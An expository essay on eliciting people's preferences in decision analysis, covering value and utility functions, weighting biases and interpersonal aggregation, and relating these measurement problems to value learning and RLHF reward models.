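# Eliciting values with and without a human analyst, and the measurement problems of learning human preferences by machine

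## What it means to elicit a person's values

Decision analysis is a set of methods for working through difficult choices with an explicit model that assigns probabilities to what might happen and numbers to how much each outcome matters. It rests on the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, and Ronald Howard of Stanford University named the field in 1966. In *Decision Analysis*, an overview for outsiders, Ralph Keeney calls it "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complicated for common sense alone.

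Elicitation usually involves two people, a decision maker and a decision analyst. The decision maker makes the choice and answers for it afterwards. The analyst is trained to interview the decision maker and build a numerical model of the decision and of what matters in it. Elicitation, the part of this work that deals with preferences, is a structured procedure for getting a person to state them in a form that a decision model can use. Analysts have written software to help with the interviews for almost as long as they have conducted them, and some of it conducts the interview itself. AI researchers have since taken up a similar task for their own reasons.

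### Why a calculation needs preferences as numbers

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, divided a decision analysis into four steps: structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the decision maker's preferences, and evaluating the alternatives. He thought the third step was the weakest. The fourth step is mostly arithmetic once the probabilities and preferences are numbers, but it cannot start without the preferences. For example, his work on a new airport for Mexico City compared development plans on capacity, cost, safety, social disruption, noise and access time. A good simulation can forecast all six for every plan, but it cannot rank a cheaper plan against a quieter one until someone specifies how much money a reduction in noise is worth.

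People usually do this in their heads. Keeney objected that an organisation may spend several years of staff time on a simulation, then hand the report to a decision maker who thinks it over for a week. He suggested moving a few months of that effort from forecasting to assessing preferences. He also thought people could answer the assessment questions without being mathematicians. For his doctoral work, he assessed the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. Ordering too little meant shortages, and ordering too much meant blood passing its legal age limit. She had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, and the assessment went smoothly. Keeney came to suspect from his practice that willingness to think hard about consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

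Fifty years later, some practitioners describe the job differently. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, writes that a decision maker who feels uneasy about a problem often has preferences that are "ill formed or absent". He sees the model as a way for people to try out their judgements, and says the analyst should never tell the client what to do. Keeney's four steps read as though the preferences already existed and had to be quantified, but if Phillips is right, the interview may help form them.

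### Preferences, values and utilities: two job offers

Suppose a person is comparing two jobs. Job A pays £48,000 a year and involves 90 minutes of commuting a day. Job B pays £40,000 and involves 30 minutes. Across all the jobs open to this person, salaries range from £30,000 to £50,000 and daily commutes from 20 to 100 minutes.

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, such as B above A. "Value" has two uses. In ordinary speech a person's values are the things the person cares about, here money and free time; in a model, the value of an outcome is a number for how good it is. An analyst can ask about either job in several ways:

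- A choice: "Would you take A or B?"
- A rating: "Call the job with £30,000 and 100 minutes 0, and the job with £50,000 and 20 minutes 100. Where would you put B?"
- A trade-off: "B pays £40,000 with 30 minutes of travel. What would a job with 90 minutes have to pay for you to like it exactly as much?"
- A standard gamble: "Keep the commute at 30 minutes. You can have £40,000 for certain, or a gamble that pays £50,000 with probability *p* and £30,000 otherwise. At what *p* would you not mind which you got?"

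Each answer is a stated judgement, as opposed to conduct observed in life, such as the job this person took last time.

A value function is a numerical representation of preferences among certain outcomes. Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010), in *Decision making under certainty and with multiple objectives*, describe the simplest and most important kind, which scores each attribute separately and adds the scores up with weights. For the job seeker, let the salary score rise evenly from 0 at £30,000 to 1 at £50,000, and the commute score from 0 at 100 minutes to 1 at 20. Say the answer to the trade-off question is £50,000. An extra hour of travel then cancels out £10,000 of pay, and the only weights that agree with this are 0.6 for salary and 0.4 for the commute:

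value = 0.6 × salary score + 0.4 × commute score

Job A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.59 and job B scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.65, so B ranks higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A would rank higher, by about 0.67 to 0.61. An error of 0.1 in one elicited weight is therefore enough to produce the wrong recommendation for this person.

Adding up the values of separate attributes also requires a form of independence between them, which Eisenführ and colleagues stress. For example, a rise in salary must be worth the same whether the commute is long or short. That condition fails for someone who would spend the extra pay on taxis to work.

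A utility function represents a person's preferences among gambles and ranks them by expected utility. Abbas (2018), in *Preference, Value, and Utility*, separates value from utility by starting from what he calls a prospect, a full description of one way things could turn out, with no uncertainty left. An uncertain alternative has several prospects, and comparing such alternatives requires a number that accounts for risk. Suppose the job seeker answers the standard gamble with *p* = 0.7. If £30,000 has a utility of 0 and £50,000 a utility of 1, then £40,000 has a utility of 0.7, although its salary score was 0.5. The usual interpretation of this difference is that the person dislikes risk.

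Mixing up the two functions gives bad advice. Imagine a third employer, also 30 minutes away, whose pay depends on a contract it may not win, with a 60% chance of £50,000 and a 40% chance of £30,000. Averaging the salary scores gives 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 for a certain £40,000. The expected utility is also 0.6, but the certain £40,000 has a utility of 0.7, so it is the better choice, which agrees with the job seeker's own answer to the gamble question. Keeney gave the same warning about value functions that a researcher had built for nine people who ran a small school district, covering pupils' results in four subjects. Keeney noted that such a function need not suit decisions whose results are uncertain.

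### Who frames, who asks, who notices, who accepts

It is more useful to classify elicitation by who does each of four jobs than by whether a computer is involved, since one nearly always is. The first job is framing the problem, which for the job seeker means deciding that salary and commute are what count. The second is asking the questions. The third is noticing when something is wrong, for instance that the person took "90 minutes" to mean each way, or keeps hesitating over job A because a sick parent lives near job B. The fourth is accepting the result as good enough to act on.

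| Arrangement | Frames the problem | Asks | Notices trouble | Accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst with software | Analyst and decision maker together | Analyst | Analyst, with the software's checks | Decision maker, after discussion |
| Program with an analyst at the start and end | Analyst, beforehand | Program | Program during the questions, analyst afterwards | Analyst and decision maker |
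| Program alone | The program's designers, or the program with the user | Program | Program, or the user unaided | User, or whatever system takes the numbers next |

Software in the first row is a support system, which the analyst uses while keeping charge of the interview. Phillips describes an early case at a British manufacturer whose board had spent 11 months failing to agree on a safer design for its best-selling product. He interviewed the managers and built the model. At the board meeting, members disputed probabilities and financial figures, and a portable IBM computer recalculated the result for each objection. The model would have favoured the old design only if three changes were made together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new design.

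The approach in the middle row dates back to at least 1974. Keeney lists a study from that year on treatments for cleft lip and palate, which used a printed questionnaire to assess utility functions for 89 clinicians and 30 parents. A researcher framed the problem and analysed the answers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a similar approach using an algorithm, which gives each participant about 40 pairwise comparisons and fits a utility function over the outcomes of allocating donor hearts. The researchers decided beforehand to ask about outcomes instead of individual allocation decisions, and later checked the fitted functions against answers they had held back. A policy built on the elicited function reached 95% of the best utility possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. Both percentages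 are calculated using the elicited function, so they show how well each policy serves that function, but not how well the function describes anyone's values.

The last row is fully automated elicitation, in which a program conducts the whole exchange and no human analyst takes part.

Elicitation can also fail when both the analyst and the client are human. Phillips tells of consultants who interviewed key people at a large company, went away to build a model, and returned with slides showing the best course of action. The client complained that they had not tackled the underlying problem. The consultants had not involved the client in framing it.

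### "Utility extraction"

People worried about advanced AI saw early on that a machine acting for humans would need some account of what humans want. *Utility extraction*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, defines the term as the "semi-automatic acquisition" of a decision maker's preferences about the outcomes of a decision problem. The purpose was to build those preferences into a "Friendly AI", whose goals would not diverge from human goals even in a "hard takeoff" (a very rapid rise in machine ability). The definition is similar to what a decision analysis textbook might give, but it does not specify who does the part that is not automatic.

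The Alignment Forum's *Utility Extraction*, the same entry on a sister site, lists three strands of research. One uses a database of utility functions already elicited from other people to work out a new person's. Another refines an estimate of the person's utility function step by step, choosing each question for the value of the information it would provide. A third infers the function from records of behaviour, without asking questions.

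The entry objects to the third method, inferring values from behaviour, because it assumes that people act consistently, and they often do not. If someone takes job A over job B one month and B over A the next, and the method must treat both choices as optimal, the only function that fits gives A and B the same utility. With enough such reversals, every option gets the same utility, which is presumably what the entry means by saying that such methods extract only "trivial" functions.

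One way to handle inconsistent choices is to allow for error. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, observed that computer scientists had many methods for learning probabilities from data but few for learning utilities, much the same gap that Keeney had found in decision analysis three decades before. Their algorithms treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true underlying function. This is a response model, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their answers or choices, errors included. The entry also cites Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who attributed the deviations to habit and past reward overruling deliberate, goal-directed valuation, and who hoped that neuroscience could be used to predict when this happens. The difference matters for the job seeker because random slips average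 out over enough choices, whereas someone who always renews the same contract from habit will produce a perfectly consistent record of something other than a considered preference.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) describes the general inference, which is to start with a range of possible utility functions, assume that people choose roughly optimally, and work out which functions would explain their choices. Ignorance complicates this inference too, since a person may have accepted a long commute only because nobody mentioned the roadworks. An earlier wording of LessWrong's *Utility Extraction* also proposed "value learners", which would hold a pool of candidate utility functions, assign each a probability, and act on the average. All of these approaches assume that there is a function to find. But according to the same wiki's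 *utility functions* entry on the Alignment Forum, human drives are not coherent, and such functions work poorly for individual people.

### Reward models and the analyst's old question

AI developers went on to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at scale. After its first training, a language model only continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for turning it into something people like to use. First, developers train the model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements, typically by showing a paid annotator two answers to the same request and asking which is better, and fit a second model to those judgements. Third, they adjust the first model so that the second model scores its answers highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training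 process that also includes tasks with checkable answers.

The second model, the reward model, gives each answer a single score. The usual way to fit it assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these predictions, so, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that the approach assumes the human has a utility function, which then serves as the reward.

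So the annotator is in roughly the job seeker's position, answering choice questions, while a response model turns the answers into numbers and no analyst asks what the annotator meant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers have worked hard on what to do with the answers and neglected whether the answers are preferences at all. In two datasets of human ratings, they removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The result therefore depends heavily on a screening decision, though this doesn't show which majority was closer to what people value, since inconsistent annotators may hold different views as well as pay less attention. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people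 probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better, and expect more problems with contested matters such as political neutrality or harm.

An analyst who doubts an answer can ask again in other words, but a training process that uses many thousands of comparisons can't, unless someone builds in a way to do so. To decide whether software should help a human analyst elicit values or replace the analyst, we need a way to measure how close each result is to what the person values. Suppose an analyst gives salary a weight of 0.6 for the job seeker, a program gives it 0.7, and the two weights lead to different job recommendations. Without such a measure, we can't tell which weight is better.

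## What the numbers on a preference scale mean

Salary weights of 0.6 and 0.7 conflict only if they refer to the same range of salaries. The job seeker's salaries ran from £30,000 to £50,000, and a weight of 0.6 on that range makes the 80-minute difference in commuting worth about £13,300. If the program had used a salary range of about £31,000 instead of £20,000, its weight of 0.7 would have expressed the same trade-off. So to compare two elicited numbers, we need to know what in each reflects the person's preferences and what comes from the choice of scale.

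### The zero and the unit

For preferences among gambles, Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, gives the standard result. If a function u represents a person's preferences, then so does

u' = a·u + b

for any b and any a above 0, and every other utility function for that person has this form. The analyst can therefore pick a convenient zero and unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they measure the same temperatures from different zeros and in different degrees.

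The result holds because expected utility is an average. Multiplying every utility by a and adding b does the same to every average, so the ranking of gambles stays as it was. The job seeker had utilities of 0 for £30,000, 0.7 for £40,000 and 1 for £50,000. With a = 50 and b = 100 these become 100, 135 and 150. Some statements about them remain true after the change and others don't:

| Statement | Original scale | New scale | Still true? |
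|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 is better than £30,000 | 0.7 against 0 | 135 against 100 | Yes |
| A certain £40,000 is better than a 60% chance of £50,000 and a 40% chance of £30,000 | 0.7 against 0.6 | 135 against 130 | Yes |
| The step from £30,000 to £40,000 is 2.33 times the step from £40,000 to £50,000 | 0.7 against 0.3 | 35 against 15 | Yes |
| £50,000 has 1.43 times the utility of £40,000 | 1 against 0.7 | 150 against 135 | No |
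| £30,000 has no utility | 0 | 100 | No |

The ratio of 2.33 in the third row includes the person's dislike of risk. The two steps were equal on the value function, so the ratio doesn't mean that the first £10,000 would please this person 2.33 times as much as the second.

We can conclude even less from rankings of outcomes that involve no uncertainty. If all we know is that someone prefers job B to job A and job A to job C, then scores of 3, 2 and 1 for B, A and C fit, and so do 900, 2 and 1. We need more information to build a value function in which the differences between scores are meaningful. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) uses strength of preference. On a hot day, a thirsty person may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee and strongly prefer either to no iced drink, so the scores for the two drinks should be close together and far above the score for having neither.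 Watching which drink the person takes does not show how strongly they prefer it.

Value scores are harder to check than probabilities. Morton points out that if a forecaster is well calibrated, half of the events she considers 50% likely will happen, and anyone can count them. No similar count can check a claim that one improvement matters twice as much as another.

### When it is legitimate to add scores

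For any number of attributes, the additive model from the first job example is:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the option's score on attribute i, often from 0 to 100, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The weights usually sum to 1. The model requires independence, which for three or more attributes means that the person's trade-off between any two does not depend on the levels of the others. With only two attributes, there are no others to vary, so the condition takes a different form, which Morton explains with pairs of houses.

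It works as follows for a second job seeker, this one in the United States. Suppose three things are true of this person:

- A raise from $50,000 to $52,000 exactly makes up for commuting 18 minutes a day instead of 10.
- The same raise exactly makes up for commuting 58 minutes instead of 50.
- A raise from $56,000 to $58,000 exactly makes up for commuting 18 minutes instead of 10.

The additive model then requires a fourth statement to be true, that a raise from $56,000 to $58,000 exactly makes up for commuting 58 minutes instead of 50. Each of the first three statements can be written as an equation between two sums of scores, and adding the second equation to the third and subtracting the first gives the fourth. If the person accepts the first three statements but disagrees with the fourth, no choice of scores and weights will make the additive model fit.

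The job seeker who would spend extra pay on taxis fails this test, and so does Morton's house buyer, who values an extra room only if the house is cheap enough to leave money for parties. Length and quality of life are a more extreme case. Zero extra years of life are worth nothing, however good the health would be, but adding separate scores for length and health would still give points for the health. Health economists therefore multiply the two, which gives the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life scaled by how good the person's health is.

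Sometimes a better choice of attributes solves the problem. A home buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but has little use for both, probably cares about having somewhere to exercise. Replacing the two attributes with access to exercise restores independence. Someone has to notice that the two are substitutes, which is part of framing the problem rather than doing the arithmetic.

### A weight belongs to a range

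Suppose the American job seeker passes the test for independence and values each minute of daily commuting at $250 of annual pay. The salaries on offer range from $50,000 to $60,000, and the commutes from 10 to 70 minutes. Each attribute's score rises evenly from 0 at its worst level to 100 at its best.

Moving salary from worst to best is worth $10,000. Moving the commute from worst to best saves 60 minutes, which at $250 a minute is worth $15,000. The weights must be in the ratio of 10 to 15, so they are 0.4 for salary and 0.6 for the commute. These are called swing weights, and each reflects how much it is worth to move an attribute from the worst to the best level in a stated range.

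Job A pays $60,000 with a 50-minute commute, and job B pays $54,000 with a 20-minute commute.

| | Salary score | Commute score | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Total with weights 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 100 | 33.3 | 60 | 78 |
| Job B | 40 | 83.3 | 66 | 54 |

Job B should win, and a direct calculation confirms this. It pays $6,000 less but saves 30 minutes, worth $7,500, so it is better by $1,500.

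The weights in the last column were once correct for the same person. Suppose that a week earlier the list had included a job paying $80,000. Salaries then ranged over $30,000, twice the $15,000 value of the range of commutes, so the right weights were 2/3 for salary and 1/3 for commute. On that wider scale, jobs A and B scored about 33 and 37, so B was still ahead. When the $80,000 job disappears, the top of the salary scale drops to $60,000, and job A wins by 24 points if nobody changes the weights. With the old weights on the new scale, a minute of commuting counts for about $83, although the person still values it at $250.

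The answer to which attribute is more important is hard to use. Morton calls such questions "meaningless", although people answer them readily. Nobody can say whether money matters more than lives without knowing how much money and how many lives. Morton compares weights to exchange rates between currencies. He notes that a decision maker may ask why safety has such a low weight. The reason may be that all the options are about equally safe.

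Some psychologists argued that precise weights hardly matter, because an average with equal weights usually ranks options in much the same order. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, accept this when the attributes are unrelated or when options that are good on one attribute tend to be good on the others. But a sensible person first discards any option that another one beats or equals on every attribute. The remaining options are each better in some ways and worse in others, as jobs A and B are, so the weights affect the choice.

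### Whether people adjust their weights

In the job example, job B scores higher only if the salary weight is below about 0.45. Someone who moved the weight only halfway from 2/3 to the correct 0.4 would still choose the wrong job. Most psychologists who have tested how people adjust their weights when a range changes have found that they adjust them too little.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collected results from eight studies. Some used a range sensitivity index, which is 1 if people fully adjust their weights to a change in range and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. Two studies that tried several conditions each had a mean index of 0.34, with individual results from 0.07 to 0.75. In a 1976 study, college students judged other students from their mid-term and final exam grades, and changing the spread of grades didn't change how heavily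 they weighted each exam. Only one of the eight studies reported a relatively high sensitivity without qualification.

The method of asking greatly affects how much the weights respond to the range. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Direct ratings of importance ignored the range. Swing weights and trade-offs responded to it, though less than they should have. Monat reports index values of 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that people take account of a range when the question makes them compare a gain on one attribute with a gain on another. Trade-offs also had their own bias, giving the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

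These results matter for automation because importance ratings are the easiest weights to collect, requiring only a form with a row of sliders. In *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*, Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012) observe that methods that ask users for simple input are the most common in practice, and conclude that no method had yet adequately met the range principle in experiments.

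People may fail to adjust their weights to the range because they already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, found almost no adjustment and suggested that participants were thinking of plausible ranges from ordinary life. Six experiments by Beattie and Baron, which Monat describes, fit this explanation. The range had no effect in five of them. The sixth used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that participants couldn't connect with anything they knew, and the weights responded strongly to the range.

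Monat concludes that analysts should let people keep their general importance weights and score every option on a global scale, which runs from the worst level the person can imagine to the best. He illustrates the danger of narrow scales with three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. A buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and stretches that $200 difference over the whole scale will choose the cheapest car, even though price is its only advantage.

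The car example shows convincingly that unadjusted weights shouldn't be used with narrow scales, but global scales have problems too. Riabacke and colleagues point out that the extremes of a global scale are hard to identify. The method also works only if the range the person has in mind matches the scale's, and there is some evidence against relying on that match. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, weights people gave with an intuitive range in mind were no better than weights given for ranges the experimenters had specified.

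### Splitting an attribute changes its weight

How attributes are listed can change their weights even if every range stays the same. Suppose one version of the job seeker's questionnaire lists "commute", and another lists "length of commute" and "crowding on the train", which together cover everything the person meant by "commute". The two weights in the second version should add up to the single weight in the first. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that the weights of the parts add up to significantly more than the weight of the whole. Researchers call this the splitting bias.

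One explanation is that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* bases a correction on this assumption. An equal division gives the commute 1/2 of the weight when it is one of two items, but 2/3 when two of three items are about commuting. A person who moves only part of the way from 2/3 towards their real preference will give too much weight to commuting.

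*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports that splitting an attribute can also lower its weight, and suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes rather than the full strength of their preferences. A standard formula for turning rankings into weights shows how this could lead splitting to either raise or lower a weight. In rank order, the formula gives two attributes weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and three attributes weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

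Splitting the commute into length and crowding can change its total weight even when a person's preferences stay the same. If a person ranks salary above the commute, the commute gets 1/3. After the split, if both parts still rank below salary, they get 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, so the total goes up. If a person ranks the commute above salary, the commute gets 2/3. After the split, if neither part alone matters as much as salary, salary moves into first place and the two parts again get 1/2 between them, so the total goes down.

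The experiments leave some doubt about how many individuals show the bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, reanalysed data from earlier studies and objected that the conclusions rested on averages over large groups. Averaged weights tend towards equality and can show a pattern that few individuals share. This is a fair objection to the estimated size of the bias, but the practical difficulty remains, because whoever writes the list of attributes can still move the weights. In a fully automated system, that person is usually a designer who never meets the user.

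### What a reward model's scores measure

Reward models avoid the question of weights, since annotators compare whole answers and nobody lists attributes. The scores come instead from how often one answer beats another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the most common basis for training reward models. For two answers A and B with scores r_A and r_B, the formula is

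P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference between two options' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other, so a 73% choice rate, or odds of 2.7 to 1, corresponds to a difference of about one point.

Only the zero point of these scores is arbitrary. The data determine the unit, since doubling every score would change a predicted rate of 73% to 88%. But the unit depends on how much the choices disagree. If A scores one point higher than B, 73% of choices between them are predicted to favor A, and this difference has no fixed relation to how much better A is.

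*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features linked by similar comparisons. Annotators normally compare two answers to the same request, so adding five points to every answer to one request, and none to the answers to another, would not change any prediction about their choices. A reward model scores all requests with the same network, which provides some indirect links through features that the answers share, but no annotator has judged whether a good recipe is worth more than a good tax calculation.

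Even within one request, a 73% choice rate can arise in very different ways. One annotator may have chosen A on 73 of 100 occasions, or 100 annotators may each have answered once, with 73 certain that A is better and 27 equally certain that B is. The difference in scores is about 1 in both cases. Asking each person the same question several times would distinguish the two cases, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers.

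Collecting more pairwise comparisons won't show how opinions are distributed within a group. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Each answer beats each other answer 50% of the time. A group that chose at random would produce the same rates. Asking people to rank all three answers at once would distinguish the two groups, because nobody in the first group puts Y at the top. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general proof that if annotators differ, pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

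Neither kind of data shows how strongly anyone feels. The 73 annotators may prefer A slightly because of its tone, while the 27 object to a serious error in it. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two corrections that annotators would almost always approve, one fixing an obvious spelling mistake and the other removing dangerous medical advice. Because the choice rates are the same, the Bradley-Terry model gives both corrections the same importance.

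Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always pick the most preferred model if it uses only comparisons that record which answer won, not by how much. Suppose one language model fixes the medical advice, an improvement worth 100, and another makes small stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each to two other answers. The second model wins on two requests out of three, so a method that uses only wins can't identify the first as better.

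One remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay for each improvement. In one study, five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A language model trained on the amounts predicted held-back amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts contained a consistent signal that the choices lacked. It is weaker evidence that the amounts measured value, because the model was tested on the same kind of answer it was trained on, and the annotators did not have to pay the sums they stated.

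### Adding up several people's scores

Whitfill and Slocum also had to combine answers from five people, some of whom gave larger amounts than others. They divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that everyone's answers had a similar spread. They justify this by saying that multiplying or dividing a utility function by a constant changes nothing. That is correct for one person, but when five people's answers are pooled, the constant used for each person determines that person's influence.

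The problem arises whenever someone adds up utilities or value scores. Each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a sum across people requires a rule for matching them. A common rule is to give everyone's worst option 0 and best option 100. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have to choose between three options:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Ben | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Cara | 100 | 95 | 0 |
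| Total | 250 | 255 | 0 |

Y wins narrowly. Then Z, which everyone ranked last, becomes unavailable. The rule now requires new scales that run from 0 to 100 over X and Y alone:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 |
| Cara | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

X now wins by a large margin, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Each new scale is a permissible rescaling of the old one, of the form a·u + b. Cara's preference for X over Y was worth 5 points in the first table and is worth 100 in the second, so it now cancels out Ben's preference for Y, which was worth 50 in the first.

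Keeping the original scale means assuming that the distance between Z and the best option matters equally to all three people, and nothing in their answers supports that. Money has a different drawback as a common unit, since richer people tend to offer more for the same improvement. Which rule to use is partly an ethical question about how much each person should count, so better questions or more data won't settle it.

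Training a reward model on pooled comparisons also involves a rule, though usually nobody chooses it openly. If Ana, Ben and Cara each compare X with Y and X wins two votes to one, X gets the higher score, and Cara's faint preference counts as much as Ben's strong one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that standard reward learning can act as a "hidden social welfare function", an unstated rule for weighing people's interests against each other. It adds that methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem.

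According to the survey, people may gain by answering strategically. In the first table, Cara could have scored Y at 80 instead of 95. Y's total would have fallen to 240, and she would have got X, her favourite. An analyst might question an answer that looked tactical, but a program that only adds up the scores would accept it.

### Ratios in place of a single unit

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) suggests describing values with relative value functions, to avoid choosing a common unit at the start. A relative value function is code that takes the names of any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values.

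Measuring things in a shared unit can hide what people know about their relative value. Suppose we measure the benefit of money in minutes of healthy life, and estimate that $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes to an average person. By the same reasoning, $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes. Someone who sees only those two ranges and treats them as unrelated will calculate that $5 is worth between 0.0015 and 17,000 times as much as $1. The true ratio is about 5. The uncertainty is in converting dollars to minutes, and it cancels out if we compare the two amounts directly.

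A relative value function keeps that information. QURI's example has four items: $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. The two sums of money have a precise ratio and so do the two risks, but any comparison between money and risk is very uncertain. Three estimates are enough for the code to fill in the whole table of comparisons. The format should also make some disagreements easier to handle, since two people who disagree about the value of climate work relative to nuclear safety work may still agree on the relative merits of several climate projects.

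QURI acknowledges that estimators need to write code, organisations need new software to store and display the results, and readers need training to understand them. It also acknowledges that a simple ratio doesn't work if an item's value may be zero or negative, and that each item needs a clear alternative for comparison. For example, one can value a presidential candidate only relative to another likely winner.

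The last two drawbacks follow from the rescaling rule at the start of this section. Changing the unit doesn't affect the ratio of two values, but moving the zero point does. Saying that $5 is worth five times as much as $1 makes sense only if zero means receiving nothing. Relative value functions therefore require a choice of baseline instead of a choice of unit, and the baseline is often easier to agree on.

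In the comments, one reader asked whether the table just showed an ordinary utility function. Someone from QURI's side replied that it is a way to present one, as long as the underlying function records how the uncertainties are related, and that it is useful for storing and combining many people's estimates. That seems a reasonable case for the format, though it claims little for the table as a method of elicitation. Someone still has to estimate how many dollars a 0.001% chance of death is worth, and in QURI's example the estimate runs from $10 to $100,000.

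## What a human analyst does in the interview

Morton divides a decision analysis into nine steps. The client first gives scores in the sixth step and weights in the seventh. Before then, the analyst and the client work out what the decision is, who has the authority to make it, what the options are and which criteria should count.

### From objectives to a table of options

Morton suggests finding the criteria by asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one. People often find this hard to answer. Morton cites research showing that they are often unsure of their own objectives, even in decisions that matter to them.

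In *Utility Assessment Based on Individualized Patient Perspectives*, Steward interviewed patients about health indirectly. He asked the patient to think of three people, such as their father, their best friend and the friend's father, and to name an important way in which two of them were healthier than the third. He then asked how the third was less healthy. The two answers became the ends of a scale in the patient's own words. He repeated this with other groups of three until the patient had no new ideas. An analyst could do the same with three jobs that a job seeker has held.

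Next, the analyst sets a range for each attribute and describes every option by its level on that attribute. Showing the client these levels before asking for any choices can help. Carlson and Bond (2006) propose that someone who has looked through a list of backpack materials and thought "I like nylon" will be less swayed by which backpacks later appear side by side.

The analyst also tests whether the attributes are independent. Morton's practical test is whether the client can value a level of one attribute without knowing the levels of the others. If the analyst asks how bad a 90-minute commute is and the job seeker replies "What does it pay?", adding up separate scores may not work.

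### Practice before the real questions

Few people have ever had to say how much one improvement is worth as a fraction of another. Anderson and Clemen (2013), in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, argue that unfamiliar questions of this kind bring out the same errors of judgement that psychologists find when people face unfamiliar decisions. Their procedure introduces the questions in three steps:

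1. **Training.** The analyst gives the client a set of values to apply in tasks unrelated to the decision. For example, the analyst might say that each minute of flying time is worth £1, that fares vary by £100 and that flights vary by 180 minutes. The client should then give flying time 1.8 times the weight of the fare. This question has a correct answer, so the client can learn the method without having to work out any preferences.
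2. **Practice.** The client answers the same kinds of question about a familiar decision, this time using their own preferences.
3. **Application.** The client turns to the decision that prompted the analysis.

Anderson and Clemen tried the procedure with two managers of oyster habitats. They wanted to reduce the prominence effect, in which people give their most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. For instance, a job seeker might say that £50,000 with a long commute is exactly as good as £40,000 with a short one, and then pick the £50,000 job when offered both. The managers' weights appeared free of the effect. That is encouraging, but two people are too few to show that the training was the reason.

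The researchers' grant summary, *Method vs. Preference Learning In Decision Analytic Preference Assessment*, separates learning how to answer such questions from learning what one wants in a new situation. The first two steps mainly help people learn the method. An oyster manager could become skilled at giving weights and still not know how much a restored reef is worth to them.

### Asking for the same number in two ways

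To score the options, Morton asks a home buyer to imagine waking up to find that their house has moved from zone C, on the edge of the city, to zone A in the centre. The buyer then imagines that it has moved only as far as zone B, and says how happy this would make them as a fraction of how happy the move to A would. If the answer is two thirds, zone B scores 67 on a scale from 0 (zone C) to 100 (zone A). The analyst can check this by asking whether moving from C to B would please the buyer twice as much as moving from B to A, as a score of 67 implies.

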